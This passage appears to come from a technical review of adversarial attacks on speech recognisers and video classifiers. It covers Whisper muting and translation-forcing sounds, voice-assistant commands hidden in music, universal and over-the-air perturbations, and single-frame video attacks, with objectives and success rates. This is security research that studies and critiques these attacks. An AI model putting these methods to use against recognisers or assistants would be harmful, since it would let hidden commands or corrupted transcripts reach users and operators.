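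Abdullah and colleagues tested 1,000 common English words on five recognisers, including two of Google's. Each recogniser got at least 85% of the words wrong at some level of distortion that the team still considered intelligible. White noise was a poor substitute, changing Google's transcriptions of only 35 of 100 clips and leaving them with a quality score of 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Damaging one speech sound in a sentence was sometimes enough to fool a recogniser. These sounds last 31 milliseconds on average. When Abdullah and colleagues removed half the components of one, Facebook's Wit service transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope". The Fourier version of the attack worked best on vowels. The errors also spread to later words, since recognisers use the words already transcribed to predict the next ones. The team roughly estimated that one damaged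 sound could spoil the next seven words on Wit but only two on Google's standard model.

A dissident on the telephone also needs the distortion to survive the call. The team took clips that had already fooled a recogniser, sent them over a mobile network to an iPhone, and transcribed the received audio. Many still caused errors. The Fourier version survived better overall, although DeepSpeech and Wit often transcribed its clips correctly after the call. The researchers suspect that the network's compression removed some of the other version's finer changes.

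In the listener study, 61 people transcribed a one-minute conversation over the phone, parts of which the team had altered. Their mean accuracy was 0.98 on the unaltered parts and 0.90 on the altered ones. The p-value for this difference was 0.024, above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set in advance but below the more common 0.05. The researchers concluded that the attack "create[s] no obstacle for human comprehension", but this is too strong, and the study is better read as weak evidence of a small loss of accuracy.

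Their claims about transfer need similar care. They report that clips made on Google's telephone model would fool any of the other four recognisers at least 42% of the time. They calculated this from how much distortion each recogniser tolerated on average, without running the clips on the other recognisers. (A detector based on temporal dependency did hardly better than guessing on the Kenansville clips.)

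Wu and Rajan (2022), in *Catch Me If You Can*, chose which components to change by audibility instead of strength. They used the same masking thresholds as Qin and colleagues, but no gradients. In each frame, they left the dominant sounds alone and either deleted all the sounds masked by them or raised those sounds to the threshold, where they should still be inaudible. The attack needs no queries to the recogniser when it is applied to every frame.

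They also tried changing only the important frames, which they found by silencing each frame in turn and checking whether the transcript changed. With their settings, a five-second clip has about 156 frames, so this search takes about 156 queries.

Their comparison on Common Voice clips includes both earlier attacks. PESQ is an automatic quality score that runs from −0.5 to 4.5, and Wu and Rajan count anything above 3 as good.

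| Attack | Time per clip | PESQ | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on Sphinx | Success on Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 780 s | 3.63 | made on it | 77% | 33% |
| Abdullah and colleagues | 18 s | 3.12 | 80% | 77% | 54% |
| Masked sounds raised, all frames | 3.5 s | 3.22 | 90% | 89% | 80% |
| Masked sounds deleted, all frames | 2.5 s | 3.13 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Masked sounds deleted, important frames | 154 s | 4.29 | 84% | 77% | 74% |

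An attack counts as successful here if it changed at least one word. The word error rate measures how much changed, and on Google it was 38% for deletion in all frames and 14% for Kenansville. The 33% success rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore counts any change to Google's transcript, whether or not it produced the attacker's sentence. Wu and Rajan's changes to every frame should be inaudible in theory, but they lowered the quality score to just above 3, and no listeners checked the result.

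### Attacking a stand-in

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tried to make commercial assistants obey chosen commands, such as "Okay Google, navigate to my home". They had no gradients, only the text and confidence scores that the companies' transcription services returned. Their first plan was to train a local substitute model to reproduce a service's answers to many recordings. A white-box attack on the substitute might then also work on the service. Earlier researchers had needed only 800 queries to get more than 90% transfer this way on image classifiers, but 5,100 queries to Google's speech service gave 25%.

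Two changes made the attack work. Chen and colleagues trained the substitute only on synthesised recordings of the commands and many variations of them, which took about 1,500 queries. They then combined this substitute, which imitated the target on a few phrases, with a large Kaldi model that was unrelated to the target but much better at recognising speech in general. Altered clips made with both models transferred much better.

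The commands were hidden in music, so listeners should hear only a song. Nearly every command worked on most of the services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. *Devil's Whisper* reports that 98% of commands worked when played to assistants through a loudspeaker, but it counted a command as successful if a single clip worked at least twice in 30 plays. None of the study's participants could identify a command after hearing it once, though the paper's demonstration page warns that the commands are easier to make out once the listener knows them.

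Since then, organisations have often built their recognisers by fine-tuning a public model such as Whisper, which saves an attacker the work of training a substitute. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, measured the consequences on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech. They ran an untargeted white-box attack on four public models and passed the results to fine-tuned versions that the attack had never queried. No sample moved by more than about 4.5% of the recording's average (root-mean-square) level. The mean word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Even fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the weakness. (A special form of fine-tuning reduced the error rate to 27.8%.)

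Transfer to unrelated models is much less reliable. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested four black-box attacks developed on recognisers trained with the CTC loss. On Whisper-small, each attack changed the word error rate by at most about 1.5 percentage points compared with unaltered speech. Using a different model to create the attacks didn't help, nor did giving the attacker the correct transcript.

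### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) attributes poor transfer between models to the use of noise optimised sample by sample, which tends to exploit peculiarities of one model. The paper's attack instead alters a description of the speech that should matter to any recogniser.

The description comes from WavLM, a self-supervised model, which means that it learned from recordings without transcripts. WavLM turns each short frame into a list of numbers that reflect, among other things, which speech sound the frame contains. A second network, the vocoder HiFi-GAN, turns such lists back into sound. With E for WavLM and V for the vocoder, the altered recording is

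x_adv = V(E(x) + δ), where ‖δ‖ / ‖E(x)‖ ≤ 0.1

so the features can move by at most a tenth of their overall size. The attacker plays x_adv to Whisper-small, computes how improbable the correct transcript has become, and follows the gradient back through Whisper and the vocoder to δ. Penalties discourage jumps between neighbouring frames and excess energy above 6,000 Hz, since both would make the voice sound artificial. Fifty steps take about ten seconds per clip.

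On LibriSpeech, this raised Whisper-small's word error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%. The same recordings produced a rate of 52.96% on Whisper-large, which the attack had not used. The rates were 39.80% on HuBERT and 42.12% on Wav2Vec2, two recognisers of a different design on which most attacks that add noise to the waveform had little effect. Without the attack term in the loss, the rate was only 6.6%, so resynthesis alone doesn't explain the errors.

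The defences tested on Whisper-small did little against the new attack. Four versions of the model trained on adversarial examples still had word error rates of 67% to 71%. With the same training, the error rate under a standard gradient attack on the waveform fell from 61% to between 8% and 10%, and under the strongest waveform attack in the comparison it fell to between 30% and 39%. With four methods that process the input first, including the purification method AudioPure, the error rate under the new attack was 57% to 79%. The attacker had not tuned the recordings to any of these defences, so an adaptive attack might do better still. But most of the defences were built for added noise, so the results are weak evidence about how well a defence designed for resynthesised speech would work.

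Ten volunteers then listened to the recordings. They judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals when comparing them directly, and noticed no distortion in 92% of clips heard without the original. When they transcribed the altered speech, their word error rate was 5.47%, close to Whisper-small's rate on unaltered speech. People therefore seem able to understand the altered speech, although the group was small and the paper gives no human error rate for the originals.

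### What each level of access has achieved

| What the attacker used | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Any chosen sentence | 100% on DeepSpeech (Carlini and Wagner) |
| Probability of each command | One chosen word out of ten | 87% (Alzantot and colleagues) |
| Letter probabilities, about 300,000 queries | Two chosen words | 35% exact (Taori and colleagues) |
| Text and confidence scores, about 1,500 queries | A chosen command hidden in music | Nearly all commands on most services (Chen and colleagues) |
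| Text only, at most 15 queries | Any wrong transcript | At least 85% of single words (Abdullah and colleagues) |
| No queries, public parent model | Any wrong transcript | 92.6% word error rate (Nafez and colleagues) |
| No queries, smaller model of the same family | Any wrong transcript | 52.96% word error rate on Whisper-large (*Beyond Waveform Robustness*) |

The rows measure different things, so their percentages can't be used to rank the attacks. An attacker who will accept any wrong transcript may need no contact with the target, but every black-box attack in the table that produced chosen words first used information from the target's outputs. Chen and colleagues needed far fewer queries than Taori's team because they got gradients from a substitute model, which they restricted to a few commands.

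The black-box results in which the attacker chose the transcribed words date from 2018 to 2020, and the companies have had years to replace the services that Chen and colleagues attacked. The 2026 results are all untargeted and come from models that researchers could run themselves. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* leaves commercial services and live transcription to future work.

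## Can one sound fool a recogniser on any speech, and does it survive being played aloud?

Most attacks on speech need a new perturbation for every recording, and the attacker must have the recording before starting. This rules out live speech. A universal perturbation avoids the problem, because the attacker computes it once and adds it to whatever anyone says later. (Universal patterns exist for video as well.)

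The attacker looks for a single δ that raises the loss over a set of n training clips x_j with transcripts y_j:

maximise (1/n) Σ_j L(f(x_j + δ), y_j) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If the clips are varied enough, δ should also work on speech outside the training set.

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, found such perturbations for DeepSpeech. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed DeepSpeech's transcript by more than half its length, measured in inserted, deleted and substituted characters. Their algorithm goes through 5,000 Common Voice clips and builds up δ as follows:

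1. Add the current δ to the next clip and transcribe the result.
2. If the transcript is already wrong enough, move on to the next clip.
3. Otherwise, follow the gradient to find a small extra change that makes it wrong enough, by raising the CTC loss of the original transcript.
4. Add this change to δ, and cut back any sample that exceeds ε.

The passes continue until the sound δ fools the recogniser on a chosen share of separate clips. The sound lasts about nine seconds, and Neekhara and colleagues crop it or pad it with silence to fit each recording.

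With a mean loudness of −32 dB, or about 2.4% of the recording's peak, the perturbation succeeded on 89% of unseen clips. This is about as loud as the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner used to make a recogniser output chosen sentences, but each of those worked on only one clip. At −42 dB, the success rate was 56%. Random noise with the same peak succeeded far less often. Neekhara and colleagues also report that 1,000 training clips gave a success rate of 80.47% at one of the limits. They give the same figure for 5,000 clips, so one of them may be a mistake.

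The perturbations partly transferred to a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different kind of network. The one at −32 dB succeeded against it on 42% of clips, and a slightly louder one on 63%.

### Muting Whisper

A perturbation added to the speech has to last as long as the speech does. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, instead put a sound of 0.64 seconds in front of the speech and left the speech itself alone. The sound makes Whisper output its end token first, which leaves the transcript empty. With s for the short sound and ⊕ for joining two recordings, the attacker looks for the s that does the following:

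maximise Σ_j log P(first token = end | s ⊕ x_j)

The sound s has only 10,240 samples, so training has few numbers to adjust. No sample may exceed 0.02, on a scale where 1 is the loudest possible value. Training s requires the model's gradients. On a high-end graphics card, it took from about half an hour for the smallest model to more than eight hours for the medium ones.

The table gives the share of clips for which Whisper wrote nothing. Each model has its own sound, trained on English transcription. The last two columns are for the same sounds when Whisper was translating into English.

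| Whisper model | English only, transcribing | Multilingual, transcribing | Multilingual, translating French | Multilingual, translating Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 94.2% |
| base | 99.0% | 99.5% | 73.1% | 7.9% |
| small | 98.6% | 98.7% | 53.4% | 65.7% |
| medium | 99.5% | 97.8% | 10.5% | 15.5% |

The transcription results come from 2,939 LibriSpeech clips not used in training. A random sound of the same length muted none of them. On three other English collections, which included TED talks and BBC broadcasts, the attack sounds still muted at least 92% of clips. The attack failed mostly on long recordings. When it failed to mute a clip on the multilingual medium model, it still shortened the transcript, from an average of 43 words to 25. The clips it muted would normally have produced 17 words on average.

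A sound made for one size of Whisper muted another size 0% of the time in all six pairings that Raina and colleagues tried. They suggest that each model represents the end token differently because, unlike a word such as "zoo", it has no real sound that every model must learn. Training on several models at once helped only partly. One sound muted the English-only tiny and base models on at least 98% of clips but never muted the small one. An attacker therefore has to know which version of Whisper the target runs.

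Raina and colleagues describe the sound as imperceptible because it is short and quieter than speech. They didn't test this on listeners, and they expect the sound to resemble static. An operator might also notice an empty transcript, so an attacker has a reason to remove only part of the text. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* studies that goal.

### Making Whisper translate

Whisper can transcribe speech or translate it into English, and the operator chooses which by giving the decoder a token. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, overrode that choice using sound alone. They had Whisper's medium model translate each training clip, then trained a sound that makes the same translation likely when the model is set to transcribe.

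On French speech, a sound of 0.64 seconds with the same limit of 0.02 made 43% of the output English. Raising the limit to 0.2 increased this to 62%, and a sound of 5.12 seconds with a limit of 2.0 reached 98%. But audio given to Whisper normally stays between −1 and 1, so a limit of 2.0 is effectively no limit, and the five-second sound can be loud.

Whisper either translated a clip entirely into English or transcribed it in French as usual, and a stronger sound made it translate more clips. With sounds trained separately for German, Russian and Korean, the strongest attack made at least 95% of the output English.

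The translations were often worse than those Whisper produces when an operator requests them. For Russian speech, 167 of them began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack. Raina and Gales suspect that the model sometimes interprets the added sound as words.

### Guessing the next words

A universal perturbation is the same whatever the speaker says. *Hearing the Unspoken*, from June 2026, describes an attack on live speech that tries to anticipate the speaker's words. The attacker listens for one to four seconds and transcribes the speech. A language model, Llama 3 8B, then predicts the next few words. A small network uses the sound and the text to generate a three-second perturbation with 1% of the speech's energy. The researchers trained this network using the gradients of Wav2Vec2, the recogniser under attack.

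In the best case, the word error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 2% to 36%. A universal perturbation of the same strength, made for the same recogniser, raised it to 17%, and the same network without any text raised it to 15%.

This result assumes that the perturbation starts the moment the attacker stops listening. The system actually needs 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. The paper also gives results for delays of half a second and one second. Averaged over the four listening times, the word error rates are:

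| Delay | Universal perturbation | Network with sound only | Network with sound and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 15.6% | 27.9% |
| 0.5 s | 13.9% | 17.1% | 19.2% |
| 1 s | 12.2% | 14.2% | 17.0% |

The text therefore adds 12 percentage points with no delay, but only 2 or 3 at the delays a live attacker would face.

It is also unclear why the text helps. When the researchers replaced the predicted words with the recogniser's transcript of the coming speech, the attack became weaker in every test without a delay. If the benefit came from correct predictions, the transcript should have helped at least as much. The researchers accept that the prediction doesn't need to match what the speaker goes on to say.

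Another baseline in the paper is probably too weak. In the new method's best case, a gradient attack with access to the whole recording and the correct transcript reached only 17%. An attacker with more information should be able to do at least as well as one with less, so the gradient attack was probably not fully optimised.

### What a room does to the sound

All of these results come from digital files. When an attack is played aloud, loudspeakers and microphones weaken some frequencies and cut others entirely, walls add echoes, and background noise covers the quietest parts. Raina and colleagues warn that even low background noise could spoil a very quiet version of their muting sound.

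An impulse response describes the echoes a microphone would record after a single sharp click, with the click first and weaker copies after it. If the response is 1 at the start and 0.5 after ten milliseconds, every sound reaches the microphone once at full strength and again at half strength ten milliseconds later. Convolution, written ∗, applies the impulse response to a whole recording. A perturbation tuned sample by sample then arrives mixed with its own echoes and usually stops working.

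The attacker rarely knows the room in advance. The standard solution is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced for images that have to survive printing and photographing. For speech, the attacker minimises the average loss over many rooms, with r for a room's impulse response:

minimise E_r [ L(f(r ∗ (x + δ)), t) ]

As a simplified example, suppose δ consists of two tones, A and B, and the recogniser outputs the target once their combined strength at the microphone reaches 1. The first room passes all of A but only 20% of B, and the second does the reverse. Let the loss be the square of the shortfall from 1.

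- With A at 1 and B at 0, the strength is 1 in the first room and 0.2 in the second. The losses are 0 and 0.64, with an average of 0.32, so the attack works in only one room.
- With both tones at 0.83, the strength is 0.83 + 0.17 = 1 in each room. Both losses are 0, and the attack works in both.

An attacker who tested only the first room would have no reason to add tone B. An attacker minimising the average loss would add it, because increasing B at the first setting reduces that loss fastest. But this robustness requires a louder perturbation, with about 39% more energy in the second setting than in the first.

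Attacks can't in practice average over every possible room, so they sample one or more rooms at each step and follow the gradient for those. Over many steps, this approximates the average over all rooms. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) combines this with the universal objective to protect private speech from commercial recognisers and those built on language models. It optimises one perturbation over many recordings and 615 measured room responses, and applies it to an encoded form of the speech instead of the waveform.

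### Simulated rooms

Qin and colleagues used expectation over transformation against Lingvo, but only in simulation. Their software calculated echoes from a room's dimensions, its reverberation time, and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. They trained on 1,000 random rooms and tested on 100 others from the same distribution.

The team started with an easier task, optimising the attack to work in one random room. They then allowed a slightly larger perturbation and required the attack to work in several random rooms at once.

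Lingvo output the exact target sentence in 63% to 65% of the tests, depending on the perturbation limit. The team's earlier examples had all failed. In the same rooms, Lingvo transcribed unaltered speech without an error in only 31% of tests.

Every listener response reported noise in these more robust examples, compared with 6% for unaltered speech. Qin and colleagues then tried to hide the noise with auditory masking. They could apply it to 81% of the examples without losing all robustness, but the success rate fell to about 50%, and 83% of responses still reported noise. The near-inaudible examples from their digital tests are therefore different recordings from those made to withstand playback in a room, which Qin and colleagues say do not yet work fully over the air.

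### Real loudspeakers

Attacks played aloud had already worked against an older type of recogniser. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs, partly because people play songs from the radio and YouTube without suspicion. They attacked Kaldi with full access to the model. They ran a spoken version of the command through the model to find which intermediate outputs were needed to produce the command's text, then changed the song by gradient descent until it produced the same outputs. To help the attack survive playback, they added a general model of loudspeaker and background noise to the optimisation.

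The team made more than 200 such songs. Kaldi recognised the commands in 100% of cases when it was given the audio file directly and in 96% when the song was played over the air. Some songs also worked on iFLYTEK, a commercial recogniser whose model the team could not inspect. An attacker can repeat a two-second command several times in one song, and only one copy has to work.

None of the more than 200 people in Yuan and colleagues' listening study identified a command. But *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) reports that about 65% of those listeners noticed abnormal noise. It also reports that the signal-to-noise ratio in Yuan and colleagues' over-the-air attacks was below 2 dB, so the perturbation had at least 63% as much energy as the song.

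In their own attack, on DeepSpeech, Yakura and Sakuma included three effects of playback in the optimisation:

- a filter that keeps the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where ordinary equipment reproduces it
- echoes from 615 measured room responses
- random noise

They used four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song, with "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" as target phrases. They played the altered clips from a small loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone in a meeting room, and also broadcast them by FM to a portable radio in the same room.

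Each of the six combinations of music and phrase had a version that worked in all ten plays by both routes. In these versions, the perturbation's energy ranged from about 5% of the music's to nearly equal to it. In every case, less energy was enough for a success rate of at least 50%.

The perfect scores need some caution, because Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions of each attack ten times and picked the quietest that never failed. They don't report playing the chosen versions again, and a version that works nine times in ten would still succeed in all ten plays about a third of the time. They also used only three short phrases, since testing one combination took more than 18 hours.

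When the optimisation included room echoes as well as the filter and the noise, the perturbation needed to hide "hello world" in the Bach clip fell from 2.6 times the music's energy to 12% of it. Without the filter, no version worked over the air.

Of the 25 people who heard each clip, between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal about the sound quality, but nobody heard the command. When they had to choose it from eight phrases, at most two people per clip picked the right one.

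Attacks at frequencies people cannot hear are a separate matter, because they exploit a weakness in the microphone and not in the recognition model.

### Playback against newer recognisers

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) tried to make Wav2Vec2, a model from 2020, output a chosen phrase. He optimised each attack over more than 700 simulated rooms at once and shifted the audio randomly in time, since a recogniser that starts processing the audio at a different moment divides it into different frames. He then played the attack audio through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop.

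The best version produced the exact phrase in four of ten plays, and its transcripts had a word error rate of 9% against the target. It never succeeded without the simulated rooms, and it succeeded once without the time shifts.

Adding a penalty for audible noise raised the attack's success rate from zero to 40%, though Protopopov had expected it to make the attack less reliable. Masking may have had little to do with the increase, because the version with the penalty also ran for 11.5 hours instead of one. The perturbation was still audible as noise, and Protopopov stopped before reaching the full penalty because the computing time grew too fast.

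Causing any wrong transcript seems much easier. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested 100 altered utterances from three speakers by playing them through a loudspeaker and recording them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech played the same way. The utterances were altered with the paper's usual digital method, without simulating a room. The attack alters features of the speech itself, which may explain why it survives playback better than faint noise does.

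The phones faced the loudspeaker, which played at a fixed volume indoors. The paper calls the test an initial validation and did not try other distances, rooms or levels of background noise. Neither of these 2026 experiments tested a commercial voice assistant, and only Protopopov's tried to control what the recogniser wrote.

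## How few frames must be changed to fool a video model?

A change to a single frame is enough to fool many action classifiers, though how often it works depends on the model, the frame and the size of the change. In their 2018 attack, Wei and colleagues used a penalty that favours altering few frames:

minimise λ·‖M·δ‖₂,₁ − log(1 − p_y(x + M·δ))

‖δ‖₂,₁ = Σ_t ‖δ_t‖₂

Here p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and the second term falls as that probability falls. The constant λ weights the penalty. The mask M is 1 on the frames the attacker may alter and 0 on the rest. The ℓ2,1 norm is the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the changes δ_t to each frame in the clip.

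For example, a change with norm 1 in each of four frames has an ℓ2,1 norm of 4, while a change with norm 2 in a single frame has an ℓ2,1 norm of 2. The ordinary ℓ2 norm of the change across the whole clip is 2 in both cases. Minimizing the ℓ2,1 norm therefore favors putting the change in one frame.

The ℓ2,1 norm shrinks small changes in a frame to zero. The gradient of ‖δ_t‖₂, the size of the change to frame t, has the same magnitude however small the change becomes, so a frame ends up unaltered if changing it would add less to the model's error than to the penalty. With the ordinary ℓ2 norm, the pull towards zero weakens as the change shrinks. Wei and colleagues found that the perturbation got smaller towards the end of the clip with both norms, but only the ℓ2,1 norm reduced it almost to zero.

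### Why early frames matter in a recurrent network

The perturbation collects at the start because the recurrent network's state carries early changes forward, while a change to the last frame has nothing after it to influence. Wei and colleagues used the mask to restrict the attack to the first few frames of 40-frame clips from UCF101:

| Altered frames | Success rate | Mean absolute perturbation |
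|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The last column apparently averages over the altered frames only. If it averaged over the whole clip, a mean of 1.93 would require the single altered frame to change by about 77 steps per pixel, but in the paper that frame looks the same as the original. The attack penalizes the size of the change but sets no fixed limit on it, so a different λ might have given different success rates.

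To test the role of memory, the team altered the first 20 frames and compared four networks. The attack succeeded on 100% of clips against LSTM and GRU networks, two recurrent designs built to retain information for a long time. It succeeded on 95.2% against a plain recurrent network and 87.3% against a network that averages the features of all frames. Perturbations made on the recurrent networks fooled the averaging network only 67% to 77% of the time.

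A model that averages over frames has no state to carry a change from one frame to the next, so a single altered frame in a 40-frame video contributes only a fortieth of the average. Altering half the frames shifts the average much more.

Altering fewer frames also saves the attacker time. One optimisation step took 2.85 seconds with all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds with one. Wei and colleagues could therefore compute a perturbation on a short opening segment and put the altered segment back into the full clip. They preferred the ordinary ℓ2 norm for this because the ℓ2,1 norm left the segment's later frames nearly untouched, so the effect spread less well into the rest of the clip.

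### Choosing the frame

The first frame is a poor one to change when attacking I3D, a 3D convolutional network. In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) applied the Wei attack to the first frame of UCF101 clips and fooled I3D only 10% of the time. They proposed a different attack, DeepSAVA.

The first is the kind of change made to the frame. DeepSAVA adds noise and also distorts the frame slightly, so that each pixel takes its colour from a nearby position in the original. A small shift like this produces a large ℓ2 norm even if the picture looks much the same. Mu and colleagues therefore penalise a loss of structural similarity (SSIM), an index that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when two images are identical.

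The second is a search for the most effective frame. Gradients can't select a frame directly, because a frame is either altered or not. DeepSAVA uses Bayesian optimisation, which works as follows:

1. Pick a frame, run the gradient attack on it and record the loss.
2. Use the results so far to estimate which frame offers the greatest expected improvement on the best one, and try that frame next.
3. After a set number of trials, run the final attack on the best frame found.

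On 100 clips, this gave the same success rates as trying every frame, and took 16 seconds per clip instead of 70.

According to the paper's conclusion, attacks that altered one frame succeeded against I3D 99.5% to 100% of the time. Those runs were limited to 100 optimisation steps but had no fixed similarity limit. The other rows in the table come from runs with a similarity limit and up to 500 steps. The noise-only column shows the Wei attack.

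| Limit on the attack | Noise only, first frame | Noise and distortion, first frame | Noise and distortion, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10.1% | 47.6% | 99.9% |
| SSIM at least 0.94 | 12.9% | 66.2% | 97.5% |
| SSIM at least 0.96 | 10.1% | 51.9% | 96.2% |
| SSIM at least 0.98 | 8.1% | 16.6% | 35.4% |

Changing one frame nearly always fools the model at a similarity limit of 0.96, but does so only about a third of the time at 0.98. These limits must apply to the altered frame and not to the average over the clip, because with 39 of 40 frames untouched, the average would be 0.975 even if the altered frame had no similarity to the original.

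Measuring attacks by SSIM favours those designed around it. When Mu and colleagues instead set an ℓ2,1 limit of 0.1, noise alone on the first frame succeeded 60% of the time, slightly more often than noise with distortion. Searching for which frame to change raised the rate to 91%, so the search helped under either measure.

Searching for which frames to alter hardly helped against a recurrent network, raising the success rate only from 56.2% to 57.2%. The search usually picked frames near the start of the clip, which fits the explanation that the network carries changes forward to later frames. In the same tests, noise alone fooled this network 53% of the time with one altered frame and 91% with four, close to the original results of Wei and colleagues.

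### Weak frames in 3D convolutional models

In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found that noise alone can fool a 3D convolutional model if the attacker puts it in the right frame. They tested three models on 4,000 clips from Kinetics-400, which has 400 action classes, and gave each model 32 frames per clip. They attacked every frame position separately, then used the most vulnerable one for each model. The table gives the success rate for different limits on how much any pixel value could change, on a scale from 0 to 255.

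| Largest change | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| 4 | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| 8 | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 97% |

In I3D, every fourth frame (the 3rd, 7th, 11th and so on) was much more vulnerable than the frames between. Hwang and colleagues trace this to the first two layers. Each filter in the first layer covers a window of five frames and advances two frames at a time. The next layer keeps only every second result, which leaves eight sets of features for 32 frames. The filters' weights for the five frames have average magnitudes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame has about 59% of the total weight. The vulnerable frames are exactly those that come fifth in the windows whose results the next layer keeps.

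SlowFast has a similar pattern for a different reason. One of its two branches processes all 32 frames and the other processes only every fourth, so the eight frames that enter both are the vulnerable ones.

The third model, ir-CSN, doesn't skip frames in its first layers and has no such pattern. Attacks on even its least vulnerable frame succeeded 75.4% of the time at the largest limit. Skipped frames and unequal weights therefore explain which frames are most vulnerable in I3D and SlowFast, but a model without them can still be vulnerable to a one-frame attack.

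An attacker doesn't need gradients to find the weak positions. Random noise of up to 64 steps, added to one frame at a time, revealed the most vulnerable position in each model, and 100 clips were enough. (Query-based attacks can rank frames by removing each one and checking how the classification changes, as *TenAd* (2025) describes.)

Hwang and colleagues also ran the Wei attack on these models and report success rates of 81% on I3D, 72% on SlowFast and 68% on ir-CSN. Mu and colleagues measured a 10% success rate on I3D, but they altered only the first frame and stopped after 100 steps. Hwang's team doesn't say how many frames it altered. The two teams also used different clips and different versions of I3D, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither gives a general success rate for the Wei attack on 3D convolutional models.

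### Attacking through optical flow

Some action classifiers have a separate network for motion, which receives optical flow instead of frames. To fool this network, an attacker has to find a pixel change that alters the estimated motion in a way that misleads it. Standard flow algorithms such as TV-L1 and Farneback don't readily provide the gradients needed to find such a change.

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, solved the problem with FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow. The classifier they attacked takes 11 frames and computes ten flow fields, one between each pair of neighbours. With C for the classifier's loss, i_n for frame n and X_n for the flow from frame n to the next one, the chain rule gives

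∂C/∂i_n = (∂C/∂X_{n−1})·(∂X_{n−1}/∂i_n) + (∂C/∂X_n)·(∂X_n/∂i_n)

Every frame except the first and the last belongs to two pairs, so altering it changes two flow fields.

The attack ranks the frames by the average size of their gradient, which Inkawhich and colleagues call saliency. It changes every pixel of the top frame by a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign and checks the classification. If the label is still correct, the attack recalculates the gradients and repeats the step on the most salient remaining frame. In one example, the classifier labelled a clip as Rowing with 99.8% confidence. After the attack changed two frames, the classifier labelled it as FrontCrawl with 49.6% confidence.

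On UCF101, attacks using the smallest step size tested, apparently about 1.3 on the 0–255 pixel scale, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 74.0% to 3.8%. The successful attacks changed an average of 2.9 of the 11 frames. Across all step sizes tested, more than 40% of successful attacks changed only one frame.

Changing all 11 frames at once, with gradients calculated once, left the accuracy at 25.7%. Changing the frames one by one without recalculating the gradients left it at 25.3%. The stronger result therefore comes from recalculating the gradients rather than from changing fewer frames.

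These numbers apply to stacks of 11 frames. UCF101 clips last 7.2 seconds on average, and the team used 12 frames per second, so a typical clip contains seven or eight stacks, and the classifier averages its predictions over them. The attack still cut accuracy on whole clips from 81.0% to 3.9%, but it went through the stacks in order until the label changed, so it may have altered more than two or three frames per clip.

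The effect was also much weaker on classifiers that used other flow algorithms. With the smallest step, accuracy fell only from 69.6% to 62.5% with TV-L1 and from 68.9% to 65.5% with Farneback. With a step seven times as large, accuracy fell to about 24% and 25%, respectively. In these tests, the attack took its gradients from the FlowNet2 model but still had to query the target for its label after each altered frame.

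### Would a viewer notice the frame?

An attack that alters few frames can still be easy to see. The ℓ2,1 norm measures how much each frame changes, but not what the change looks like. Brightening every pixel of a frame by 10 steps has the same norm as brightening a random half of them by 10 and darkening the rest by 10. The first change could appear as a flash and the second as faint grain. Each frame also usually has to change more when the attacker may alter fewer of them, as the rising averages in Wei and colleagues' results show.

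Hwang and colleagues tested whether 15 people could see the changes, using four videos altered for each of the three models at all four limits. Participants watched the original and altered versions for three seconds each and said whether they noticed a difference. They also compared the altered frame with its original as still images, for two seconds each. They often spotted the stronger changes in the still images. In the videos, where the altered frame appears for only 33 or 40 milliseconds, they reported a difference less often than when they were shown two identical copies. They easily noticed a different attack that shifts the overall colour of every frame.

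This is good evidence that noise of up to 16 steps in one frame is hard to notice during playback, although four videos are a small sample. It doesn't apply to stronger changes, or to someone who pauses on the altered frame. Mu and colleagues describe DeepSAVA's distorted frame as a little shaky but not obvious, and they report no test with viewers. They say the distortions survive video compression better than added noise, which compression may remove, but they give no figures.

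"Sparse" can also refer to pixels rather than frames. Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz (2018), in *Targeted Nonlinear Adversarial Perturbations in Images and Videos*, penalised the sum of absolute changes over all the pixels of a clip, which favours leaving many pixels unchanged but can still alter every frame. They tried it on five Kinetics clips against I3D, and some of the altered views were blurred or had lost colour.

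### Transformers and video language models

The classifiers in these tests date from 2021 or earlier, and none is a transformer. A transformer links all frames directly, so changing one frame can affect how it processes the others, but this may not be enough to change the label.

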